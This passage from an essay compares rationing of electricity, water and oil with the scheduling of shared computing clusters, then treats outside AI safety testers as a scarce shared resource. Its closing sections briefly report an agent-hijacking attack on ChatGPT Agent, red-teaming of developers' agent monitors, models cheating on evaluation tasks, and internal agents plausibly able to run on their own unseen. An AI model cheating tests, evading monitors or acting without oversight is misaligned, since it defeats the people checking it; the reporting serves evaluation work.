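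That label is too harsh. A factory that moved its afternoon shift to midnight fully obeyed the law and relieved the grid when it mattered, but its monthly electricity use stayed the same. Chubu was also saving electricity that summer, which makes the savings elsewhere look smaller. Neither point easily explains why, when prices rose in Tokyo in September 2012 and in Kansai in May 2013, the supposed free riders cut their use while the firms that had answered the request did not. An operator that relies on only one method may fail to influence many of its users.

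### What firms did to comply

Large factories met the limit mostly without using less electricity overall. Kimura and Nishio estimate that 40% of the factories' reduction came from running their own generators and 30% from moving work to other hours. Half of the large industrial sites that replied had shifted work to the night or early morning, compared with 22% of small ones. Commercial buildings got over 70% of their reduction from lighting and air conditioning. Offices raised their average thermostat setting from 26.0°C to 27.6°C and removed about a quarter of their lamps.

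The costs fell unevenly. Large industrial sites spent an average of 15 million yen on compliance, while other sites spent 2.4 million. About 61% of large industrial sites reported harm to their business, compared with roughly 30% of small users. Offices and shops could cut their use more easily, and 61% of commercial sites said saving electricity had cost them nothing. Requiring the same percentage cut from everyone was simple and looked fair, but it was much harder for a steelworks to meet than for an office with more lighting than it needed.

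If members of a computing cluster responded to a compulsory cut by renting machines from a commercial cloud, as the factories turned to generators, the pool would get its hours back but total use wouldn't fall. In safety testing, a developer could free evaluator-days by using its own staff instead, but then the tests wouldn't be independent.

### What lasted after the limit ended

The government lifted the limit in Tokyo on 9 September 2011, about two weeks early, and set no target there for 2012. In the summer of 2012, Tokyo still used 12.7% less than in 2010, about two thirds of the first year's saving. Tohoku's saving fell from 18% to 5.2%. Damage from the disaster had inflated the 18% figure. The energy agency's estimate, which tried to remove that effect, was 12.3%.

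Factories largely gave up night shifts and generators once they were free to, while dimmer lights and warmer offices remained common. Kansai again had a voluntary 10% target in 2012 and this time met it, with a cut of 11.1%. *Responding to electricity shortfalls*, a later article based on annual surveys up to 2014, reports that most of the 2011 savings lasted almost four years.

Manufacturers' total consumption went back up much sooner. Okajima and colleagues found no significant saving in Tokyo in early 2012, and none in Kansai, where the government had repeated its request for the winter. The Kyoto households, by contrast, responded as strongly after a break as they had the first time. Manufacturers may have been unwilling to disrupt production again unless they believed blackouts were close.

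### California's request, mandate and second request

California tried voluntary cuts first, then mandatory ones. In January 2014, in the third year of a drought, Governor Jerry Brown asked residents to use 20% less water. Between June 2014 and early 2015, towns and cities used only about 9% less than in the same months of 2013. In April 2015, with the mountain snowpack at a record low, Brown ordered a 25% cut.

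The order applied to water suppliers, who then had to make their customers save water by raising prices, restricting lawn watering or issuing fines. Each supplier with more than 3,000 connections had its own target, based on residential use per person and measured against 2013, according to the California Water Association. Targets ranged from 4% to 36%, which avoided one fault of Japan's uniform 15% cut by requiring far larger cuts from places with large lawns than from places that already used little water.

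Water News Network's *Valley water savers rejoice* reports that California cut its water use by 24.5% over the twelve months from June 2015, half a point short of the 25% ordered. Savings were 28% in May 2016 but only about 20% in November 2015, when people water their gardens less and so have less water to save.

Of the small suppliers that reported to the State Water Board, the regulator, 80% complied, 13% did not, and the board couldn't judge the other 7%. In October 2015 the board fined four larger suppliers $61,000 each. One was Beverly Hills, a city for which that was a modest sum.

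From June 2016, California's water suppliers could set their own targets if they could show they had enough water for three more dry years. In September, the saving was 18.3%, compared with 26.2% a year earlier, according to the State Water Board's *Statewide Water Savings Top 18 Percent in September* (2016). About 70% of the earlier saving thus remained after the state's targets ended. Among the suppliers that had met this condition, 132 still saved more than 20%, while some others went back to using hundreds of gallons per person per day and saved little.

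Much of the 18.3% cut was probably left over from the mandatory order, so it doesn't prove that a request works nearly as well as an order. Households that had replaced their lawns with gravel, for example, wouldn't put the grass back just because the regulation changed. Statewide bans on the most wasteful uses were also still in force. The board said it might bring back mandatory targets in January if the winter was dry, so suppliers still faced the threat of an order, though one with no fixed trigger.

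In July 2021, during the next drought, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for a voluntary 15% cut, measured from 2020. Californians saved less than half of that before he withdrew the request in March 2023. The baseline may explain some of the shortfall, because the more of its earlier savings a town had kept, the harder it was to cut another 15%. If a town had kept half of an earlier 25% cut, it would have used 87.5% as much water in 2020 as in 2013. Another 15% cut would bring that down to about 74%, slightly below the level that Brown's order had required.

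### Brazil's quotas, bonuses and surcharges

Brazil got most of its electricity from dams, and in 2001 a drought left many of them nearly empty. From June 2001 to February 2002 the government rationed power in most of the country. The usual household quota was 80% of average use in the same season of the previous year. The smallest users didn't have to cut, and earned a bonus if they did. Larger households paid surcharges of 50% to 200% on part of their use, and those that repeatedly exceeded their quota could lose power for several days. Industrial users had to cut their use by 15% to 25%, depending on the sector, and large companies could trade their quotas.

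The quotas cut electricity use by about 20%. According to Pasquier, this was the largest saving among the countries in a 2005 International Energy Agency study of emergency programmes, and the smallest was 0.5%, in France. The countries differed in many other ways, including how much electricity they needed to save.

Brazil's legal quota came with higher prices, payments for saving and the threat of disconnection, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much of the saving came from the quota itself. The southern states had enough water and stayed outside the rationing, so economists can compare them with the rationed states, but southerners also had less reason to worry about blackouts. The economist François Gerard later found that roughly half of the reduction in household use persisted for years after the quotas ended. That is probably better than an appeal alone would achieve,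 and closer to the Kyoto households' response to higher prices.

### The oil treaty and the 5% pledge of 1979

Oil importers wrote a mandatory fallback into the treaty that founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974. If the members as a group lose at least 7% of their oil supply, each must cut its consumption by 7%. If they lose 12%, the required cut is 10%. The cuts take effect unless a special majority votes to stop them. The EU's gas regulation instead required a majority vote to start mandatory cuts, so a few reluctant governments had far more power to block them.

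The treaty has weaknesses too. It sets no fine, and members with more oil in reserve than the treaty requires can draw on the extra instead of reducing consumption.

In early 1979 the Iranian revolution removed less than the 7% of supply needed to activate the treaty. Instead, the members voluntarily pledged in March to cut their demand by about 2 million barrels a day, or 5% of their consumption, with each government free to choose its methods. They fell short that year. Oil companies and large users, expecting worse, rushed to fill their tanks, which pushed prices up further. Oil use dropped more clearly in 1980, but by then prices had more than doubled and several economies were in recession.

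The pledge had a numerical target and a small group of parties who met regularly, two of the things that helped groups in laboratory experiments. But it didn't stop companies from buying more oil than they burned. A pool that limits use but lets members hoard has the same gap. Developers could, for instance, book evaluators months ahead in case they needed them.

### Advice, orders and prices in 2026

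The war in the Gulf caused a far larger loss. Oil flows through the Strait of Hormuz fell from about 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million between March and May, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). The IEA's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026) confirms that members must still keep measures to restrain demand ready. Their main joint response, however, was to release 400 million barrels from emergency stocks. To reduce demand, the agency offered governments, firms and households a list of ten options.

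Some of the IEA's options for saving oil are advice, and others need a rule. The IEA estimates that three extra days a week of working from home could reduce a country's oil use in cars by 2% to 6%. Lowering speed limits by 10 kilometres an hour could save 1% to 6%, and letting cars into large cities only on alternate days, by number plate, could save 1% to 5%. These estimates of what is possible give rules no obvious advantage over advice, so any advantage would have to come from more people complying.

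By August, 58 governments had taken measures to save energy, according to an IEA official at a webinar reported by Winston (2026) for S&P Global. The count doesn't separate orders from advice. The measures included encouraging people to work or study from home, which is advice, and restricting official travel, which is an order only to the government's own staff. India's cap on industrial gas use was compulsory for private firms, but it covered gas, not oil. Meanwhile, 94 governments had introduced price caps, fuel subsidies or tax relief, which protect households but give them less reason to cut their energy use.

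World demand for oil and other liquid fuels was 5.6% lower in May than a year earlier, at 99.2 million barrels a day, and 4.5% lower in July. These falls shouldn't be credited to government measures, because the main international crude price had reached a record $144 a barrel in April, airports across the Middle East had suspended flights, and some importers couldn't get certain fuels at any price. China's crude imports fell by 40% between February and May, but its consumption didn't have to fall nearly as much because it had built up large stocks beforehand. Neither the IEA nor S&P gives a figure for how much appeals or orders saved on their own.

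### Why mandates tend to look better than they are

Governments usually ask people to cut their use first, and order them to when asking has failed or the shortage has become worse. Orders therefore tend to come when people are most frightened and most willing to save anyway, which economists call a selection problem.

Suppose a request saves 10% in a mild shortage and 18% in a severe one, and an order always saves 5 percentage points more than a request. If a government issues orders only in severe shortages, recorded savings will be 10% under requests and 23% under orders. Orders will appear to add 13 points, but 8 of those come from the severity of the shortage. The comparison can also understate the effect of an order if people have already made the easy savings before it is issued and only the difficult ones remain.

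| Case | Target | Legal status | Penalty | Measured saving | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, large users, 2011 | 15% | Mandatory | Up to 1 million yen per hour | 27% | Recent blackouts |
| Tokyo, small firms and households, 2011 | 15% | Voluntary | None | 19% and 11% | Recent blackouts |
| Kansai, all users, 2011 | 10% | Voluntary | None | 8% | No blackouts beforehand |
| California, 2014–15 | 20% | Voluntary | None for missing the target | About 9% | Earlier stage of the drought |
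| California, 2015–16 | 25% | Mandatory for suppliers | Fines | 24.5% | Worst of the drought |
| California, September 2016 | Set by most suppliers themselves | Mostly no state mandate | Varied | 18.3% | Changes made under the mandate |
| California, 2021–23 | 15% | Voluntary | None for missing the target | Less than half the target | Lower baseline |
| Brazil, 2001–02 | 20% for most households | Mandatory | Surcharges, disconnection | About 20% | Bonuses and higher prices |
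| IEA members, 1979 | 5% | Voluntary | None | Below the target | Stockpiling and rising prices |
| World oil, 2026 | No common figure | Mixed | Varied | 5.6% in May | Record prices and missing supply |

California's figures have this problem at both the start and the end of the mandatory order. The state imposed the order when the drought was at its worst and relaxed it after a wetter winter. Comparing the order with the earlier request or the later, looser rules will probably exaggerate the order's effect.

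Comparing Tokyo with Kansai has a similar flaw. A 2012 briefing by the Kanto Bureau of Economy, Trade and Industry explained that officials set no legal limit in western Japan because they judged that appeals and transfers of power between regions would be enough. The stated shortages were similar, at 6.2% in Kansai and 7.3% in the east, but Kansai hadn't had rolling blackouts in the spring.

The comparison between large and small users within Tokyo and Tohoku is the least affected by other factors. Both groups had the same target, weather and crisis, and their prices were stable. The government used a 500 kW threshold to decide who faced mandatory cuts, rather than whether users had heeded an earlier appeal. Comparing firms just above 500 kW with firms just below it would be an even better test, since they would hardly differ in size.

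Even this comparison may understate the law's effect. One of the government's reasons for the legal limit was fairness between users. A shopkeeper who knew that a nearby factory faced a fine for exceeding it had less reason to feel that others were wasting the power he saved. If this made small firms more willing to save, part of their 19% cut also depended on the limit, even though it didn't apply to them.

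## How shared computing is rationed in practice

A shared computing cluster records everything its users run, and its operator can refuse any of it, whereas Japan's power companies had no hourly records for households in 2011. To run a program, users normally submit a job, stating how many processors and how much memory it needs and for how long, and software called a scheduler determines when it runs.

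Users of one university cluster submitted about 3.7 million jobs between July and December 2025, according to King's College London's *HPC and sustainability* (2026). No committee could review that many requests, and an appeal to use less would have to reach thousands of people as they submitted jobs. King's runs Slurm, a widely used scheduler. DTU Physics' *Slurm job scheduler*, a guide from the Technical University of Denmark, gives settings that make Slurm reject users without an account and hold a job if the group's remaining allocation is too small to finish it.

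### Fair-share: overuse now, wait later

Slurm can also slow heavy users down without cutting them off. Each project has a share of the machine, and the scheduler lowers a project's priority as its recent use rises relative to that share. The formula in SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm*, published by the company that develops Slurm, is

*F* = 2^(−*U*/*S*),

where *S* is the project's share of the machine, *U* is its share of everyone's recent use, and *F* is a priority factor between 0 and 1.

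| Recent use compared with share | Priority factor |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Half | 0.71 |
| Exactly its share | 0.5 |
| Twice its share | 0.25 |
| Three times its share | 0.125 |

Older use counts for less. The operator sets a half-life, which is the time it takes a project's recorded use to halve once the project stops running jobs. Suppose the half-life is a week and a project with a 10% share has been using 20% of a busy machine. If the project stops running jobs, its factor rises from 0.25 to 0.5 after one week and to 0.71 after two.

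SchedMD's *Priority and Fair Trees* (2019) describes a job's priority as a weighted sum of fair-share, waiting time, job size and other factors, with the operator choosing the weights. If fair-share and waiting time have equal weight, and the waiting factor rises steadily to its maximum over 14 days, a project at twice its share has to wait about three and a half days longer than one at its share. The penalty for overuse is therefore a delay whose length the operator can set.

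A fair-share rule doesn't cap use, so a project far over its share can still start a job at once if processors are free. This makes the rule better than a fixed quota, which can leave machines idle while people wait for next month's allowance. But it deters overuse only by projects that will need the machine again. A project in its last month has no future priority to protect. A developer that expects the AI race to be over by next quarter is in a similar position.

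The penalty also falls partly on colleagues. In SchedMD's worked example, two users share an account and each has 5% of the machine. One has used 25% of it and the other hasn't run anything. The idle user's factor is still only 0.125, because the formula counts some of their colleague's use against them. Fair Tree, Slurm's default algorithm since 2019, likewise compares accounts before it compares the people in them. Members of an account therefore have a reason to watch each other's use, and complaining is easy because they usually work in the same building.

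### Why users ask for more than they need

Users have an innocent reason to overstate their needs. The scheduler normally kills a job that runs past its time limit or exceeds its memory, and the user may lose days of work, so it is safer to ask for 64 gigabytes (GB) when 40 would probably do. The spare 24 GB then sit idle. Schedulers discourage overstatement a little, because they can fit short jobs into gaps that are too brief for longer requests.

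Some users also exaggerate their needs to get a larger share, and whether that works depends on the rule. Suppose two users each need 12 GB of memory and there are only 18 GB. If the operator divides the memory in proportion to requests, each gets 9 GB, but a user who asks for 24 GB instead gets 12 GB. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) reports a worse case at a search company that gave dedicated machines to teams that could show they kept them busy. Its engineers added infinite loops to their code to make the machines look busy.

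A simple rule called max-min fairness can ration a single resource. Every user has an equal claim, and whatever one user doesn't want goes to the others. If three users share a processor and one wants only 20% of it, the other two get 40% each. A user who already wants more than an equal share gains nothing by asking for still more.

But clusters have several resources, and users need them in different proportions. Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) extends the same idea by comparing users' shares of their dominant resource, the one each user takes the largest fraction of. In Ghodsi and colleagues' example, two users share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory, and each wants to run as many tasks as possible.

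| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Each task needs | 1 processor, 4 GB | 3 processors, 1 GB |
| Fraction of all processors per task | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Fraction of all memory per task | 2/9 | 1/18 |
| Dominant resource | Memory | Processors |
| Tasks under DRF | 3 | 2 |
| Total received | 3 processors, 12 GB | 6 processors, 2 GB |
| Share of dominant resource | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If A runs *x* tasks and B runs *y*, DRF makes their dominant shares equal, so 2*x*/9 = *y*/3, or *y* = 2*x*/3. The processors run out first, when *x* + 3*y* = 9. Substituting for *y* gives 3*x* = 9, so A runs three tasks and B runs two. Together they use all 9 processors and 14 GB of memory. If each had taken half the machine, with 4.5 processors and 9 GB, A could have run only two whole tasks and B one.

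If A claims to need 6 GB per task instead of 4, each of its tasks counts as a third of the memory. Each of B's tasks uses a third of the processors, so the scheduler gives them two tasks each. One processor and 4 GB remain, which would be enough for A's third task if it had reported its real needs. A therefore runs two tasks instead of three. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that no user can get more by misstating what a task needs.

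Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) doesn't check whether tasks are worth running, and a user who can open a second account can get a second share. The operator still has to know who its users are, which is easy for a research cluster. Ostrom put this requirement first among her design principles.

### Sharing a power supply

Processors can sprint, meaning they run faster for a short time by drawing more power. Data centres often install more machines than their power supply could run at full speed, assuming that few will need full speed at once. In *The Computational Sprinting Game*, Fan, Zahedi and Lee (2016) asked what happens when each user decides independently whether to sprint.

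A chip in their model can sprint for about 150 seconds and then needs about 300 seconds to cool. Sprinting makes typical data-analysis programs run two to seven times faster but uses 1.8 times the power. The chips share a circuit breaker, which holds if fewer than a quarter of them sprint at once. Above that, the risk of tripping it rises, and if more than three quarters sprint, it is certain to trip. Batteries then power the machines through the current sprint, but no chip may sprint again until the batteries have recharged, which takes 20 to 25 minutes.

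Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with measurements from real programs. When all of them sprinted at every opportunity, they spent more than half their time waiting for batteries. A user who expects this has no reason to behave differently, as the condition for sprinting shows. It is worth sprinting if the immediate gain exceeds

δ(*V*ₐ − *V*꜀)(1 − *P*),

where *P* is the chance that the breaker trips, *V*ₐ is the value of being free to sprint next time, *V*꜀ is the value of having to cool instead, and δ is the discount factor from the earlier models. If a trip is certain, the expression is zero and any gain at all justifies a sprint. There is no point in saving a sprint for later when later will be spent recharging.

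A coordinator can bring about a better equilibrium by collecting a profile of each user's program and working out a threshold for when that user should sprint. Each threshold is the user's best response to what the others are doing, so the user gains nothing by ignoring it. Under this scheme, users completed up to 6.8 times as many tasks per second as under greedy sprinting. For most programs, this rate was about 90% of what the coordinator could have achieved by imposing the best thresholds for the group.

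The users here hold back out of self-interest. With 1,000 of them, each can ignore their own effect on the breaker, but their own chip has to cool after a sprint, so they save the sprint for when it helps most. Two programs show what happens without that motive. Linear regression gained about equally from sprinting at any moment, so its users sprinted constantly and reached only 36% of the cooperative result. Users of a statistics program called Correlation reached 65%.

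Imposing the thresholds that are best for the group would help those users most, but that requires control of the machines. Fan and colleagues point out that users with full privileges on their own machines could ignore a policy that went against their interests, sprint whenever they liked and trip the breaker for everybody.

### A lower default speed in Edinburgh

Some supercomputer operators have tried to save power with their users' consent. ARCHER2, Britain's national supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, serves more than 3,000 researchers. In late 2022, as governments in continental Europe were trying to save gas, ARCHER2 (2022) warned that Britain's electricity grid might come under severe pressure that winter. On 12 December it lowered the default speed of its processors from 2.25 to 2.0 gigahertz. Users could restore the old speed by adding one line to a job.

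The change cut the average power draw of the machine's computing cabinets from 3,010 kilowatts (kW) to 2,530 kW, according to Jackson, Simpson and Turner (2023), in *Emissions and energy efficiency on large-scale high performance computing facilities*. An earlier change to a hardware setting, in May 2022, had saved 210 kW and slowed programs by at most 1%. Together the two changes cut power by 21%.

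The December change was much more noticeable to users, because the processors had in practice been boosting to about 2.8 GHz. Jackson and colleagues tested seven programs at both settings. ARCHER2 charges users for machine time rather than energy, so a slower program also uses more of a project's allocation, as the last column shows.

| Program | Loss of speed | Energy saved per job | Extra machine time charged |
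|---|---|---|---|
| VASP (materials) | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| CASTEP (materials) | 7% | 12% | 8% |
| ONETEP (materials) | 8% | 18% | 9% |
| CP2K (materials) | 9% | 7% | 10% |
| GROMACS (biomolecules) | 17% | 8% | 20% |
| Nektar++ (engineering) | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| LAMMPS (several fields) | 26% | 8% | 35% |

A LAMMPS user who accepted the new default CPU speed would have used 35% more machine time to save 8% of the energy, and the saving would have gone to the grid and the operator. ARCHER2 automatically kept programs at the old speed if it expected them to slow by more than 10%, rather than relying on users to accept the loss, and encouraged everyone else to test their own. The exemptions probably missed some cases. In January 2023 a climate modeller, Seb, reported in *Change CPU frequency on ARCHER2* that runs were taking about 25% longer than in November and asked how to switch back to see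 if the new speed was the cause.

Jackson and colleagues don't say how many users opted out, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much work stayed at the lower speed. The energy and speed figures for the seven test programs imply that each drew between 15% and 36% less power while running at that speed. The cabinets as a whole drew 16% less. Even if every slowed job had saved 36%, more than two fifths of the machine's work must have stayed at the lower speed. If the saving was 20%, about the average for the four materials programs, the share would be around four fifths. The remainder includes programs that ARCHER2 itself exempted, so users deliberately switched back a smaller share than that. These estimates assume that the seven programs are typical of what people run.

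A proper count would be better. In April, Smith, Rodriguez Herrera and colleagues (2023) wrote in *ARCHER2 CSE Quarterly Report* that staff were evaluating the change and hoped to share results in the next quarter. Their next report, *ARCHER2 Quarterly Report* (2023), described other service improvements in the same place and didn't mention the evaluation.

The saving seems to have lasted. ARCHER2's *Energy use and emissions* still lists 2.0 GHz as the default and gives an average of 0.41 kW per node (one of the machine's 5,860 computers) for the first half of 2024. The estimate for a busy node before either change was 0.51 kW. ARCHER2's users had to act only to opt out of the saving, whereas the Kyoto households had to act on every appeal.

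Asking people to run fewer jobs would have achieved much less. An idle node on ARCHER2 still draws about half as much power as a busy one. The machine is also more than 90% full, so if one project had held back, another would have taken its place. This restraint would have helped with a shortage of computing time, but it would have saved almost no electricity.

### Cuts without asking, and rewards for saving

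In July 2024, CINES, France's national computing centre for higher education, lowered the speed of the GPUs in its Adastra supercomputer from 1.7 to 1.5 GHz to reduce running costs. It didn't tell users, who learned of the change only at the end of the year. In *Optimizing GPU Frequency for Sustainable HPC*, Hautreux, Alaoui and Malaboeuf compared the six months before the change with the six months after. Average power fell from 553 to 513 kW even though the machine was busier, and they estimated the saving at 14% per active node. They searched the support tickets for complaints about speed and found none.

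The 14% saving per working node is probably a little high, because Hautreux and colleagues divided the power of all 356 nodes, including idle ones, by the number that were working, and fewer nodes were idle in the second period. If an idle node draws half a kilowatt, which is a guess, the saving is about 12%.

The gain was much smaller for AI. Across twelve AI benchmarks, the lower speed cut energy use by 2% on average and slowed programs by about 1%, but four used more energy. A compute pool that mostly trains AI models can't count on savings like ARCHER2's from a modest cut in speed, though a larger one might save more.

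Adastra's operator saved power without any restraint from its users, and hardly anyone seems to have noticed. Consent still mattered, because a user whose job takes 4% longer has lost something. If an operator makes such changes in secret, its users may also be less cooperative when it needs to ask them for a larger sacrifice.

RIKEN, the research institute that runs the Fugaku supercomputer in Kobe, Japan, rewards restraint instead. Users can choose power-saving settings for each job, and jobs that save power earn "Fugaku points", which users can exchange for higher priority. This corrects the fault in ARCHER2's charges, because users who give up some speed wait less in the queue. The scheme also needs a well-chosen baseline for power use. Some programs spend most of their time waiting for data and draw little power at any setting, so a bad baseline would reward their users for doing nothing.

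### When the grid runs short

Commercial AI data centres are far larger than these machines. Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to sites that can draw 75 megawatts (MW) or more. ARCHER2's total saving was less than 1% of that threshold.

The Texas law has a voluntary stage and a compulsory one. It requires the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to buy demand reductions from large users through competitive bids before an expected emergency. If the emergency still occurs, ERCOT can order large sites with backup generators to run on them or cut their use. Large sites that connect after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them remotely before or during controlled blackouts. These compulsory measures depend on grid conditions, so a data centre may still lose power after selling ERCOT every reduction it could.

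That makes the threat of disconnection a poor incentive to save early, though the payments may be enough. The threat is at least credible, because ERCOT can disconnect a data centre without its cooperation, a vote among governments, or proof of a breach.

Elsewhere in the United States, companies have mostly made their own contracts. In August 2025 Google announced agreements with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce the power its AI work draws when the grid is under strain. A trial in Phoenix in May 2025 provides some evidence that such cuts are technically possible. The start-up Emerald AI cut the power of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours. Users had labelled their jobs beforehand by how much delay they could accept, and Emerald AI's software slowed or paused the flexible ones. However, Emerald AI sells this software, and 256 GPUs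 is tiny next to a modern training cluster. The trial also doesn't show whether companies will accept such cuts when a model is due.

The hardest dispute has involved PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states. Its area includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. In August 2025 PJM suggested that some large new users should connect without guaranteed supply, so that it could cut them off first in a shortage. It would ask for volunteers and, if too few came forward, assign the status to others. Data-centre companies objected that this singled them out and that PJM had no authority over retail customers, and PJM dropped the compulsory part. Its market monitor argued instead that PJM shouldn't connect users it couldn't reliably serve.

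In November PJM's members voted on a dozen competing proposals, and none won enough support. In January 2026 its board chose a compromise that required large new users either to bring their own generation or to accept power cuts before an emergency. As EU governments had done with gas, the members who would bear the cost of a fallback managed to soften it. A company in a hurry can still avoid the cuts by paying to build a power station.

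A data centre can use less grid power without doing less computing. It can switch to diesel generators and keep training, as Japan's factories ran their own generators in 2011. The company can also move work to a site in another state. Cutting grid power in these ways still helps prevent blackouts, but it would not slow AI development.

### Where the operator's control ends

Fair-share scheduling, dominant resource fairness and remote disconnection all work because one operator controls the machines and the users have accepted its terms. The largest AI developers control much of the computing they use. A developer can use a scheduler to strictly ration its researchers' use of its own cluster, but its managers can raise the limit they set, so to rivals the limit is a voluntary target.

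A cloud company operates the hardware that developers rent from it, and its contracts could let it cap their use. But it has little reason to turn away business from its largest customers, and a capped developer could rent from a competitor. The cap would hold only if all the main cloud companies applied it, and competition law might not let them agree to do so.

A government can regulate the data centres on its own territory, as Texas does, but no operator can throttle machines in both the United States and China. The two governments would have to let outsiders check their clusters or take each other's figures on trust. A foreign inspector who found a breach could report it but could not shut down the machines.

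Without an operator, users will hold back only if doing so benefits them, as it did for most of the simulated users sharing a power supply. They waited because sprinting now would keep them from sprinting later, when it would help more. A developer that values every week of extra speed equally has no such reason to wait, so it is more like the linear-regression users, who sprinted whenever they could.

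## Safety testing as a shared resource

Safety testing has no operator to ration it, and most of the large developers rely on the same few outside organisations.

### The main testers

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its budget that year was about £66 million. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. OpenAI gives both institutions access under voluntary agreements.

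In 2025, CAISI used such access to find two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the AI. The full attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The team needed experts in ordinary computer security and in AI agents, and few people know both fields well.

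The best-known private testers are METR and Apollo Research, a London group that studies whether models work covertly against their developers. Irregular, a commercial security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well models can hack. In a survey by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named all three and the British and American institutes as its outside testers. METR has also worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon.

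### What runs short

METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and had fewer than 50 in October 2026. Developers can move far more people than that at short notice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, more than three times METR's staff.

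The dated publications on METR's website give a rough idea of how it has used its people.

| METR's publications | 2025 | 2026, to early November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on particular models | 9 | 2 |
| Assessments of developers' risk reports, monitoring or incidents | 2 | 8 |

These counts suggest that METR now spends less of its time testing individual models and more examining the companies, although they don't measure effort, and METR also publishes results for other models on a chart without writing a full report. Of the eight assessments in 2026, five concerned only Anthropic, two only OpenAI, and one covered four developers. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it was willing to show METR rather than how dangerous its models were.

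Some of this work needs very few people. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR published a report on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI.

Evaluators also need good security before a developer will trust them with an unreleased model. METR (2026) lists some of its precautions, including regular access checks, automatic escalation of alerts left unresolved for 12 hours, and security tests or audits at least once a year. Attackers still stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and later probed its public systems (METR, 2026). The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A new evaluator has to pay for similar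 protection before its first confidential test, so the supply of evaluators grows more slowly than the money available for them.

METR is also short of tasks long enough to challenge the best models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

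Long tasks are expensive to make, partly because the best way to find out how long one takes is to have skilled people do it. If three people each try a 40-hour task, they spend 120 hours on it before any model attempts it. Models may also cheat. METR (2026) found that its time-horizon result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

More staff and longer tasks would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about what a model will do in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford University, added that results vary for more reasons when evaluators test a whole system or several agents together. A developer may therefore need many more tests for an agent than for a chatbot to get reliable results.

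### Access, payment and secrecy

Testers don't need a developer's permission if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Three of METR's nine model reports in 2025 covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developers' involvement. But METR could only test these models after anyone could download them.

The developer of a closed model decides what to give testers. OpenAI let METR use the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and let OpenAI's communications and legal staff review and approve its report before publication.

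Developers can save evaluators' time by asking them to check the developer's tests instead of repeating them. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Its researchers retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Repeating this would have taken a great deal of computing and staff time, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review the methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final process in response to some of their advice and explained why it didn't act on the rest. However, this kind of review can miss a problem that doesn't appear in the developer's own results.

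The evaluators are paid in different ways or not at all. METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI pays its assessors in money or subsidised computing, and the payment doesn't depend on what they find.

Anthropic's payments to Faculty raise a harder question about independence because Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has had a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer from inside while doing other significant business with it. Faculty may still test the models well, but if it offends Anthropic, Accenture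 could lose more than the evaluation fee.

Secrecy can also limit what the public learns. Reuters saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). The same facts can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a description of how a developer trained its model could help a rival copy the model, but may also explain why it cheats.

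### Who waits for whom

No known rule makes one developer wait while evaluators finish with another's model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lets developers choose when and how deeply to involve outside assessors. The White House accord calls for external auditors but does not set the order in which they review developers' models.

Suppose two developers each want METR to test a model in the two weeks before launch, but METR has enough people to test only one. METR can turn one developer down but can't make it postpone its launch. METR would presumably want to test the more dangerous model first, but it may not know which one that is until it has tested both. Managers of Britain's public computing service, by contrast, can pause one project to make room for urgent work.

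METR came closest to a shared timetable in early 2026, when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period, from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR published the results on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment ended.

A fixed period like this reduces the competition for evaluators just before launches. It also covers models that companies already use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means and the motive to start running on their own without anyone knowing, which is one reason to test those models early. But the assessment was a pilot and depended on the four companies' consent. A fixed period also can't replace tests before a launch, because a developer may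 finish a much more capable model the week after it ends.

### The interruptions of summer 2026

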